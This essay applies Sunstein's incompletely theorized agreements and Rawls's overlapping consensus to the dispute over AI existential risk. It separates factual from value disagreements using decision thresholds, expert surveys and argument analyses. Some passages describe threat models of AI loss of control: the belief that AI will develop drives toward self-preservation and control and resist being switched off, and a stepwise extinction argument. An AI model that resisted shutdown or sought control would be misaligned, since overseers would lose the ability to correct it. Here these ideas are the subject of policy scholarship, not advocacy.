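# Agreement without shared reasons when the dispute is about facts: the case of AI risk

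## Two models of agreement without shared reasons, and the split over AI risk

People often support the same law for different reasons. A religious believer and an atheist may both want freedom of worship, though neither accepts the other's argument for it. Legal and political theorists have studied such agreements mainly as a way for people with opposed moral or religious views to live under common rules. The two best-known accounts are by Americans: the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of incompletely theorized agreements and the political philosopher John Rawls's account of overlapping consensus.

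The dispute over the risks of advanced AI poses the same practical problem, but here the two sides disagree largely about what will happen. Some researchers think AI could well cause human extinction, while others think the chance is too small to guide policy. Hardly anyone on either side thinks extinction would be acceptable. People who expect very different futures still have to settle on rules for the same companies.

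### Sunstein: agreement on a result

In his Harvard lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) asked how law is possible among people who sharply disagree about basic values. He answered that judges and legislators mostly leave the values unsettled. They agree on who wins the case, or on a narrow rule, and on a modest explanation for it. In such an incompletely theorized agreement, the parties accept a particular result or rule without agreeing on the deeper theory behind it.

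One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. One supporter believes that humans have obligations to species, or to nature as such. Another values the part that species play in keeping ecosystems stable, and a third hopes that obscure species will yield medicines. All of them can support the same statute without converting one another.

Two of those three reasons contain a claim about the world. If biologists showed that the loss of a rare beetle almost never disturbs an ecosystem, the supporter who cares about ecosystems would have less reason to protect beetles, while the supporter who believes in obligations to nature would not have to change her mind. Sunstein does not dwell on this difference, but it may be the one that matters most in disputes over AI.

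On Sunstein's account, a person who theorizes a subject completely has a general theory and the steps that lead from it to a concrete conclusion. Few people have both. An agreement can therefore lack the general theory or its application to a concrete case, and Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of incomplete agreement on this basis.

Agreement on an abstract principle leaves particular cases unsettled. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Sunstein observes that legislators often create large regulatory agencies this way, by requiring that regulation be "feasible" or "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety". Officials who took no part in the bargain then have to work out what those terms mean in practice.

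People can agree on a mid-level principle while disagreeing about why it holds and how it applies. For example, people who accept that government must not restrict speech without showing a clear and present danger may disagree about whether the principle rests on utility or on Kantian ideas about persons, and about whether it lets officials stop a particular speech by members of the Ku Klux Klan.

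Sunstein was most interested in agreement on a particular result and the low-level rule that accounts for it, because judges have to decide many cases quickly and in groups. People can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that it applies to the defendant Jones, without much of a theory of punishment. He also described judges who agreed that the Supreme Court should not overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that then protected abortion in the United States. Some respected precedent, some cared about women's equality or privacy, and some thought that restrictions on abortion would not protect fetuses in practice. That last reason is factual, like the hope for medicines.

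These kinds of agreement postpone different amounts of disagreement. Suppose that a legislature is considering rules for AI developers. A duty to keep AI "safe" is an abstraction, and nearly everyone could sign it. A duty to test each model for dangerous abilities before release is a mid-level principle. A duty to report every accident above a stated size to a regulator within fifteen days is a particular rule. Agreeing on "safe" leaves the whole factual disagreement unresolved, and an official who thinks catastrophe likely will apply the word very differently from one who thinks it nearly impossible. The reporting duty leaves much less to dispute later, but it is harder to get people to sign. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, later kept only two kinds, agreement on abstract formulations and agreement on particular doctrines and practices. He argued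 that abstract formulations help people to write a constitution and particular agreements help them to live under one.

The lectures also describe a case in which missing facts, as well as conflicting values, made agreement difficult. The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to set sentences by their deterrent effect, but nobody had evidence that tied detailed variations in punishment to crimes prevented. The commission dropped both theories and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences. This let the commissioners get around both the conflict of values and the gap in evidence, but people who write rules for AI have far less past practice to average.

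Sunstein did not think that agreement makes a rule good. He pointed out that everyone might agree on the meaning of a rule that bans anyone under twenty from working, and the rule would still be unjust and inefficient.

### Rawls: agreement on principles

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked the more general question of how a democratic society can stay just and stable when its citizens hold religious, moral and philosophical views that will never converge. He proposed that citizens can support the same political principles, each from his or her own view, and he called this an overlapping consensus. In his model case, some citizens hold a faith that itself calls for toleration, because belief must be free. Others start from a liberal moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and others from a loose collection of values that don't form a single system. All endorse the same basic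 liberties. Rawls wanted this support to be sincere enough that a group would keep to the principles even if it became strong enough to impose its own view on everyone else.

In a footnote to the lectures, Sunstein called the two ideas related but "far from the same". He was looking for agreement on particulars among people who differ on general principles. He read Rawls as more interested in the possibility that people who differ on particulars can agree on abstractions and use that agreement for political purposes. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, therefore advised people who disagree on an abstraction to move to something more particular, whereas Rawls thought that deeper conflicts require people to move to higher levels of abstraction. Sunstein doubted that Rawls's approach would work in actual democracies, since citizens disagree about what is right as much as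 about what is good, and many distrust abstractions altogether.

Negotiators who followed Sunstein's advice on AI would seek agreement on single rules, such as a duty to report accidents. Those who followed Rawls's would seek agreement on principles about who may decide and how, for instance that no company may impose a grave risk on the public without the public's consent. People can accept that principle whatever their forecast, but they would still disagree about whether a given AI model imposes a grave risk. This is a reason to suspect that agreement on principles is less useful here than agreement on single rules.

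Rawls's account also uses the terms public reason and reasonable disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes public reason as the idea that the rules of common life must be justifiable to everyone over whom they claim authority, which for Rawls means justifying basic laws by considerations that all reasonable citizens could accept. Reasonable disagreement arises from the normal working of human reason under fairly good conditions, not from irrationality, prejudice or self-interest.

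### The split over AI risk

A forecast is a stated probability or date for a future event, and a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People in the AI dispute differ widely on both. Here, "the concerned" are people who give AI catastrophe a high probability, and "the sceptics" are people who give it a low one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* shows the contrast most starkly. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mainly people with strong records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.12%, lower by a factor of more than 160.

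Estimates vary within larger groups too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) revisits a 2023 survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of an expert panel in May and June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive. The median expert gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). At the high end, Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

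These questions differ, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the wording cannot explain the whole gap. Sudden extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity, so anyone who gives it a 50% chance has to give the panel's event at least a 50% chance.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert surveyed in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work without costing more than five times as much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,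 give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

There is good reason to call this mainly a factual disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under two assumptions about the speed of AI progress. Assuming slow progress, with AI only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 2%. Assuming rapid progress, with AI that can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the figure was 10%. The experts' values were the same in both answers, so a different assumption about the speed of progress was enough to raise the estimate fivefold.

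The dispute is still partly about values. Two people who both put the risk at 1% may disagree about how much economic growth to give up to halve it, or how much weight to give people not yet born.

Kauk found that 241 language models gave similar estimates of AI risk, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. But he thinks these estimates probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published surveys of the same experts who are divided over the risk. A sceptic in a negotiation would therefore have no reason to defer to them as neutral.

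### Two questions for anyone who relies on such an agreement

It is unclear whether the two models work when the split is factual. One of the most important of Sunstein's seven arguments for incompletely theorized agreements is about respect. He argues that judges should not attack people's deepest and most defining commitments when they can decide the case without doing so. A probability is not obviously a commitment of that sort. Scientists routinely tell colleagues that their estimates are too high, and it is hard to see why a lawmaker should avoid doing so out of courtesy. People have sought agreement on AI without settling this question. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an incompletely theorized agreement on AI policy in 2021, and in 2025 writers from *AI 2027* and its sceptical rival, *AI as Normal Technology*, published a joint essay on what they agree about.

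The other question is whether such an agreement is easier to break. Each party stays for its own reason, so the agreement lasts only as long as every one of those reasons does. A reason that consists of a forecast can be proved wrong on a particular day, unlike the belief that humans have obligations to nature. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter only 30%, to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of it that he had found with the company's AI, and the community around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day. The proof settled the disagreement about thirteen years before the deadline.

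AI timelines also change quickly. In forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published less than three months before their November update, even the member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that, before 2029, AI would be so good at research that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than stop using it. By November, all of them thought this was likely in 2027.

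However, many forecasters change their views very little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, during a period of very fast progress. One level is a large step on that scale, so the figure may hide some changes of view. Moral views also change, and Sunstein considered openness to new facts an advantage of incompletely theorized agreements. That openness is less welcome to a party that has already spent money or given something up because it trusted the agreement to last.

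A person who has to build an agreement of this kind, or to judge one that others have built, can take the work in this order:

1. Work out how much of the dispute is about facts. If the parties would still disagree about the policy after accepting the same forecast, part of the dispute is about values.
2. Check whether the reasons that Sunstein and Rawls gave for leaving deep disagreements alone also apply to the factual part. Where they do not, it may be better to argue the facts out.
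3. Look for policies that each side would support at its own forecast. This depends on each party's decision threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which it thinks the policy is worth its cost.
4. Check whether the parties' reasons conflict. The economist Philippe Mongin used the term spurious unanimity for agreement on an option among people whose reasons for it conflict, and such agreement is weaker evidence that the option is good than it looks.
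5. Estimate how new evidence will move each side. The useful evidence concerns the cruxes, the questions whose answers would substantially change a person's forecast.
6. Judge how soon the agreement is likely to break, and whether a moral agreement in its place would really have lasted longer.
7. Write terms that can survive a change in the evidence, for instance with conditional commitments, in which a party promises to act in a stated way if a stated event occurs.

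## Working out how much of a dispute is about facts

Suppose two legislators disagree about a bill that would make AI developers test their most capable models before release. Anyone trying to bring them to agreement needs to know whether they differ in their forecasts or their values, because new evidence may end a dispute about forecasts but not one about values.

### The decision threshold

A short cost-benefit calculation keeps the two apart. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody adopts the policy, L the loss if the harm occurs, r the share of the risk that the policy removes, and C the cost of the policy. Without the policy, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the country also pays C. A person who wants the smaller total therefore backs the policy when

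p × (1 − r) × L + C < p × L

Subtracting p × (1 − r) × L from both sides gives

p × r × L > C

The left side is the expected benefit of the policy. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the condition on p:

p > C / (r × L)

The right side is the person's decision threshold. Suppose the testing bill costs $20 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. Then r × L is $1 trillion, and the threshold is $20 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 2%.

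Ann and Ben accept all of those figures. Ann thinks the disaster has a 10% chance, so for her the bill has an expected benefit of $100 billion, and she votes for it. Ben puts the chance at 0.5%, which makes the expected benefit $5 billion, and he votes against it. They have the same values and would vote the same way if they agreed on the probability.

Carla, Dan and Erin all put the chance at 1%. Dan accepts the same loss and cost as Ann and Ben, and votes against the bill. Carla also counts what people not yet born would lose, which raises her L to $50 trillion and lowers her threshold to 0.4%. Erin accepts Dan's L, but she doesn't think the public should care about the profits AI companies would forgo, which make up three quarters of the cost. That makes her C $5 billion and her threshold 0.5%. Carla and Erin both vote for the bill, and no discovery about AI would settle their disagreement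 with Dan.

| Person | p | L | C | Threshold | Expected benefit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | $10 trillion | $20 billion | 2% | $100 billion | For |
| Ben | 0.5% | $10 trillion | $20 billion | 2% | $5 billion | Against |
| Carla | 1% | $50 trillion | $20 billion | 0.4% | $50 billion | For |
| Dan | 1% | $10 trillion | $20 billion | 2% | $10 billion | Against |
| Erin | 1% | $10 trillion | $5 billion | 0.5% | $10 billion | For |

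The votes alone do not distinguish Ann from Carla, or Ben from Dan, because a vote shows only whether a person's p is above or below their own threshold. Ben and Dan could even give the same speech, since both can truthfully say that the risk is too small to justify the cost.

### The test question

To separate them, we can ask each side, "If you accepted the other side's probability, would you still disagree?" Ann would vote against the bill if she accepted Ben's 0.5%, and Ben would vote for it if he accepted Ann's 10%, so their dispute is about facts. Carla would still vote for the bill at Ben's 0.5%, and she and Dan disagree even though they already share a forecast.

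The question can miss a disagreement about values when the forecasts are far apart. If Carla's p were 10% and Dan's 0.1%, with their thresholds unchanged, each would switch sides on accepting the other's number, so the dispute would look purely factual. But if new evidence then brought both of them to 1%, they would vote against each other, as in the table. It therefore helps to also ask each party at what probability they would change their vote. If their answers are far apart, they may still vote against each other after their forecasts converge.

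A "yes" to the test question does not prove that the rest of the dispute is about values, either, because how much risk a policy removes is a factual matter. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, from the blog Truth on the Market, grants that AI is risky and asks whether a proposed fix targets the point where the risk arises, which is a dispute about r. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If so, r is negative, and no value of p could justify the restriction.

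L and C each combine a fact with a value. How much a law would slow growth is a forecast, but how much that growth matters is a value judgment. So the test question must be asked again for each term: would you still disagree if you accepted the other side's estimate of how well the policy works, and of what it would cost? The part of the dispute that remains after accepting all of these estimates is about values.

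Sometimes people's values make the forecast almost irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it rules out every life that might otherwise follow. Raising L a thousandfold in the example lowers the threshold from 2% to 0.002%, and a person with that threshold will back the bill on nearly any forecast. At the other extreme, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which many of the concerned would call an emergency.

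The relevant p is the probability of harm without the policy, but forecasters often report the probability all things considered, including the laws they expect governments to pass. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, some forecasters doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to lead to protective rules. It would be circular to cite their low forecasts as a reason not to pass such rules.

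### Where the parties to the AI dispute disagree

The two best-known rival camps, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor, have in effect answered the test question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they grant that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives and enters use within the decade. Both camps define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team grants that AI will be a broadly normal technology until strong AGI arrives. So each side would largely accept the other's picture of the world if it accepted the other's forecast. They could still disagree about policy, because they could differ over r and C.

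Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the same division in a much larger body of argument. They used a group of language models to break guests' statements about AI risk into conclusions and premises, working from transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and 2026. The models compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, identified where the two conflicted, and marked a conflict as a root if it did not follow from another.

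On average, 40% of the roots of the disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. The first three are all factual, and together they make up about 85%. One pair was the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance of catastrophe is effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second try.

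Other AI disputes in the same corpus have a different mix of factual and value disagreements. The investor Ray Dalio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are about causes, such as whether displaced workers will recover without help from the state. The other two are about whether a transition that benefits people on average is good enough to leave alone. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's dispute with Eugenia Kuyda, who makes AI companions, is entirely about values. He objects to the companions because he doubts that comfort from a machine counts as the good she is trying to measure, but he doesn't contest the figures she cites on reduced loneliness.

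Values probably play a larger part in a fight over a bill than the 11% for existential risk suggests. Podcast guests mostly argue about whether the danger is real, which is a question about p, and have less reason to say what they would give up to reduce it. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer more than two fifths of the value premises. The models could easily miss a conflict between two inferred premises, or find one that isn't there.

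*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of experts on this question. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two thirds came from academics, 16% from industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, before and after reading a short passage about AI. Field based the statements on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

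The answers formed two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and 51% agreed that such drives will emerge. These are beliefs about what AI systems will be like, so they affect p.

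These beliefs were also correlated with policy preferences. Asked when humanity should build AGI, 23% chose "as fast as possible", 28% "soon", 42% "eventually, but not soon" and 7% "never". Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about switching AI off 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. We would expect this if factual beliefs drove the preferences, although some people may choose beliefs that suit their existing preferences.

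Some of the answers are hard to sort. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Those who agreed with both thought the risk was smaller than people say but still large enough to be concerned about. In addition, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a prediction about when AGI will arrive with a judgement about how much the distant future matters.

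Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought that people can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlations are weak, mostly between −0.1 and −0.3, and people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. The passages also hardly changed anyone's answers, although they took only a few minutes to read. The survey had a 10% response rate and included only ten safety researchers, so it is better evidence that the two clusters exist than of how large they are among experts.

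For the size of the disagreement about p, the best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set it up with 339 experts to collect precise monthly forecasts that events can prove wrong. Wave 9, its survey of May and June 2026, is the source of the 2% and 10% estimates, under slow and rapid progress, for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert also gave figures for two earlier dates:

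| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disagreement about the pace of progress can therefore put two people on opposite sides of a threshold of, say, 4%. But this disagreement explains only part of the split between the concerned and the sceptics. A fivefold difference is much smaller than the more than 160-fold gap in the institute's 2023 study, so the two sides must also disagree about what very capable AI would do.

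Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found the same thing in economics. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about the effects of very capable AI, rather than about how soon it would arrive. Anyone sorting a dispute could copy the survey design. The researchers asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and what they expected to happen to the economy under each scenario. They also asked what six policies would do to output and employment, and separately whether respondents supported them. The answers give estimates of p, r and support, so a reader can see which of them any two people share.

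Narayanan and Kapoor's position has moved the same way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects.

In Wave 9, experts and superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting contests) also nearly agreed about one harm. Asked for the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. Members of the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, most probably through AI errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks.

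Suppose a safety rule would remove a fifth of the risk of a $100 billion accident. Its expected benefit is $12.4 billion at the experts' probability and $14 billion at the superforecasters'. The difference in probability would lead the two groups to disagree about the rule only if its cost fell between those figures. If an expert and a superforecaster do disagree about such a rule, the reason is almost certainly something else, such as whether they think it would work.

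Shared forecasts can also leave the larger question open. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median expert forecast of 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. If a policy turned rapid progress into slow progress, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would fall from 10% to 2% by the panel's medians, which makes r 80%. If a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of the eight billion people alive today, or 800 million, the policy would prevent at least 64 million expected deaths. But if the gap in disease deaths lasted from 2050 to 2100, the policy would also lead to roughly 58 million more deaths from those diseases.

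The comparison is crude because it leaves out the extra ten years of American life expectancy that the experts forecast for 2100 under rapid progress, and every death beyond the first tenth of humanity. Progress that a government had slowed might also differ from progress that was slow on its own. Still, the totals are close enough that two people could accept all of these forecasts and vote differently. One might think a collapse of civilisation is worse than the same number of separate deaths, while the other gives priority to preventing the near-certain deaths of poor people.

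### Disagreements that do not sort cleanly

Some disagreements, such as how much proof to demand before acting, don't fit neatly under any of the four terms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no existing estimate of existential risk deserves a role in policy, and they don't offer a rival one. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and the record of smaller impacts. Nobody has comparable records or theory for extinction by AI, so a forecaster's number is a guess.

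A good track record doesn't help much either, in their view. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better, so a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers and never be found out.

These claims are factual, and a person who accepts them could still want to act. AI as Normal Technology goes further and argues that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", because the policies in question restrict freedom. On this view, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument applies the idea of public reason to forecasts, and it rests on a value. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also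 a forecast without a track record, and someone who cared less about liberty might ask both sides for the same evidence.

People worried about AI risk reply that proof may come too late, a difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority. It considers failing to prevent a catastrophe a worse mistake than passing a needless law.

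A negotiator can partly separate the two parts of this dispute. Asking a sceptic what observation would raise their estimate helps identify the factual part. Asking whether they would demand equally strong evidence that the policy does harm helps identify the rest. Anyone who would demand more evidence for acting than for waiting, whatever the facts turned out to be, has a view about which mistake is worse. The formula represents that view as a higher C.

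Sometimes a person gives two kinds of reason together. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who held that the present problems of AI deserve full attention and that many predictions about its future abilities are speculative. The first is a judgement of priorities that someone could keep while accepting a high p, while the second is a doubt about p itself.

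Trust in long arguments is another hard case. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue for extinction risk through a series of claims: AI will not stop at human ability, superhuman AI will pursue goals, those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and building such a system would be lethal. If the conclusion needs all four, its probability is the product of theirs, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each step 67% arrives at 20%, the concerned group's figure in 2023. Someone who gives each step 19% arrives at about 0.13%, close to the sceptics' figure. Ordinary disagreements at each step can therefore produce a gap that looks like a difference in worldview.

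The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study found that the sceptics also distrusted such arguments as a type and gave more weight to real-world demonstrations. Length alone is a poor reason for that distrust, since in Koçak and colleagues' corpus pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. Structure may matter more. LeCun's argument reaches its conclusion by three separate routes, so it can still hold if one fails, whereas Yampolskiy's is a single nested argument. The concerned can also turn the same uncertainty around and list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. How often arguments of this form have led to true forecasts is a factual question, so this disagreement is about facts, although no one has a long enough record to settle it.

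Finally, the parties may not be talking about the same thing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball says that people mean "radically different things" by "artificial intelligence". Some mean systems that will soon do all human intellectual work. Others mean better versions of today's chatbots, and think the stronger systems are impossible or refuse to take them seriously. A person who means better chatbots can call AI safe without contradicting a person who means the stronger systems and calls them deadly. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception is that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

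Terms that sound more precise have the same problem. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a long literature disputing the meaning of "intelligence" and "generality", the two ideas behind the term. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's timeline survey set the bar at doing nearly all non-physical work. A system could meet one definition years before the other, so two people with identical expectations could report different timelines.

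Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in which a forecast's bearing on policy depended on a definition. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The two wrote that if they agreed with this forecast, they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority. The question, however, judged intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the forecast on those terms but saw no reason for the policy, because they thought exam results were a poor guide to what a system could do in the world.

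The test question works only after the parties have agreed on the event that the probability refers to. A negotiator can ask whether, by a given date, an AI system will be able to run a company's research without human staff or break into a power grid unaided, rather than whether AGI will arrive. If the parties disagreed about AGI but give the same answer to the more specific question, they were disagreeing about what "AGI" means.

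## Whether the two models' justifications cover factual disputes

People who differ mainly in their forecasts can argue about them, or they can leave them unsettled and look for a rule that both sides accept. Sunstein and Rawls gave reasons for leaving deep disagreements unsettled, but they were thinking mostly of moral and religious disagreements, and not all of their reasons apply to forecasts.

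### Sunstein's arguments that carry over

The most obvious of Sunstein's seven arguments for incompletely theorized agreements is that they let people decide a case even if they never agree on general principles. He adds that a society could not be stable if its deepest disagreements came up in every dispute. Both points also apply to disagreements about forecasts. A legislature voting on an AI testing bill this year cannot wait until 2100 to learn whose estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was better.

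People with different forecasts can, however, combine their answers much more easily than moral opponents can. There is no obvious midpoint between having a duty to protect nature and having none, but the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% average to about 10%. That is well above Ann and Ben's 2% decision threshold, so they would vote for the bill. Multiplying the two estimates and taking the square root instead gives 1.5%, and they would vote against it. With forecasts this far apart, the choice of method decides the policy, and each side can work out beforehand which method suits it. The parties would still need to agree at least on a method.

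Sunstein also argues from limited time and capacity. Most lawyers and officials could not complete a theory of equality or punishment, so he thinks it practical, and suitably modest, for them to decide cases without one. Few legislators could work through the whole case for and against extinction by AI either. But busy people can defer to someone who knows more about a factual question, as they do when they consult a doctor, though they are usually less willing to defer on values. Lack of time is therefore a good reason to leave a factual question open only if the two sides have no expert whom they both trust, as is mostly true in the dispute over AI risk.

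The argument from openness to "new facts and perspectives" seems well suited to factual disputes. In Sunstein's example, judges might at one time compare homosexual relations to incest and later find the comparison bizarre, and equality law can change with their views because no court has fixed a complete theory of equality. Similarly, a duty to report AI accidents needs no redrafting when estimates of catastrophic risk change, if its text does not depend on them. But Sunstein was thinking of judges, who regularly get new cases. A statute stays the same until legislators find time to amend it, so an AI law is open to new facts only if someone has the job of reviewing it.

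### Sunstein's arguments that weaken or fail

The argument from plural values does not carry over to disputes about facts. Sunstein holds that human goods differ in kind and that no one can rank them on a single scale, so a general theory of free speech or property will be too crude. If one person defends free speech for the sake of democracy and another for the sake of autonomy, both may be pointing to a real good, and a law that serves both goods is better for it. But 20% and 0.12% are competing estimates of the same AI risk, so a law that gives some weight to each is a compromise between two estimates, at least one of which is badly wrong.

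Sunstein also says that general theories are likely to contain errors. This applies to sweeping accounts of the future of AI, whether they predict an explosion of ability or slow adoption. But it is a reason to distrust both accounts, not to think that each is partly true.

In Sunstein's example of endangered species, the hope for medicines is a forecast, so he cannot have meant to exclude forecasts. But the three supporters do not contradict one another. The person who hopes for medicines can also accept that humans have obligations to nature, whereas a sceptic who accepted the 20% would no longer be a sceptic. If the concerned and the sceptics back the same rule because of their forecasts, each side has to think the other's reason is false. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

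Sunstein's point about precedent is also weaker for factual disputes. He thinks incompletely theorized agreements suit a legal system that treats past decisions as fixed, because anyone with an ambitious theory would have to disregard many of them. Similarly, a government that officially believed in a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI would have to rethink much of its law on trade, companies and research, and it can avoid this by agreeing only on a single reporting duty. But precedent has no authority over facts. Although a judge has some reason to follow an earlier ruling on what equality requires, an earlier finding that AI poses no serious danger gives nobody a reason to believe it after the evidence has changed.

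Sunstein also argues that when judges avoid large theories, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", and may win on another occasion. This argument suits the sceptics. A company can accept a duty to report accidents without admitting that its product might kill everyone, and it can campaign for repeal if the duty proves pointless. But someone who thinks that a rejected bill was the best chance of preventing extinction believes that they may have lost the world, and that there may be no other occasion. Such a person has less reason to accept defeat calmly than the loser of a case about free speech. The argument also suits some sceptics less well, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect restrictions on AI to raise the risk.

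### Whether a forecast can be a demonstrable error

The argument from respect has three exceptions. Sunstein thinks that judges who want to reaffirm *Roe v. Wade* should do so without challenging the belief that a fetus is a human being, if they can. But he thinks it is proper to contest a commitment that rests on "demonstrable errors of fact or logic", that denies the basic dignity of all human beings, or that people must contest to solve a genuine problem.

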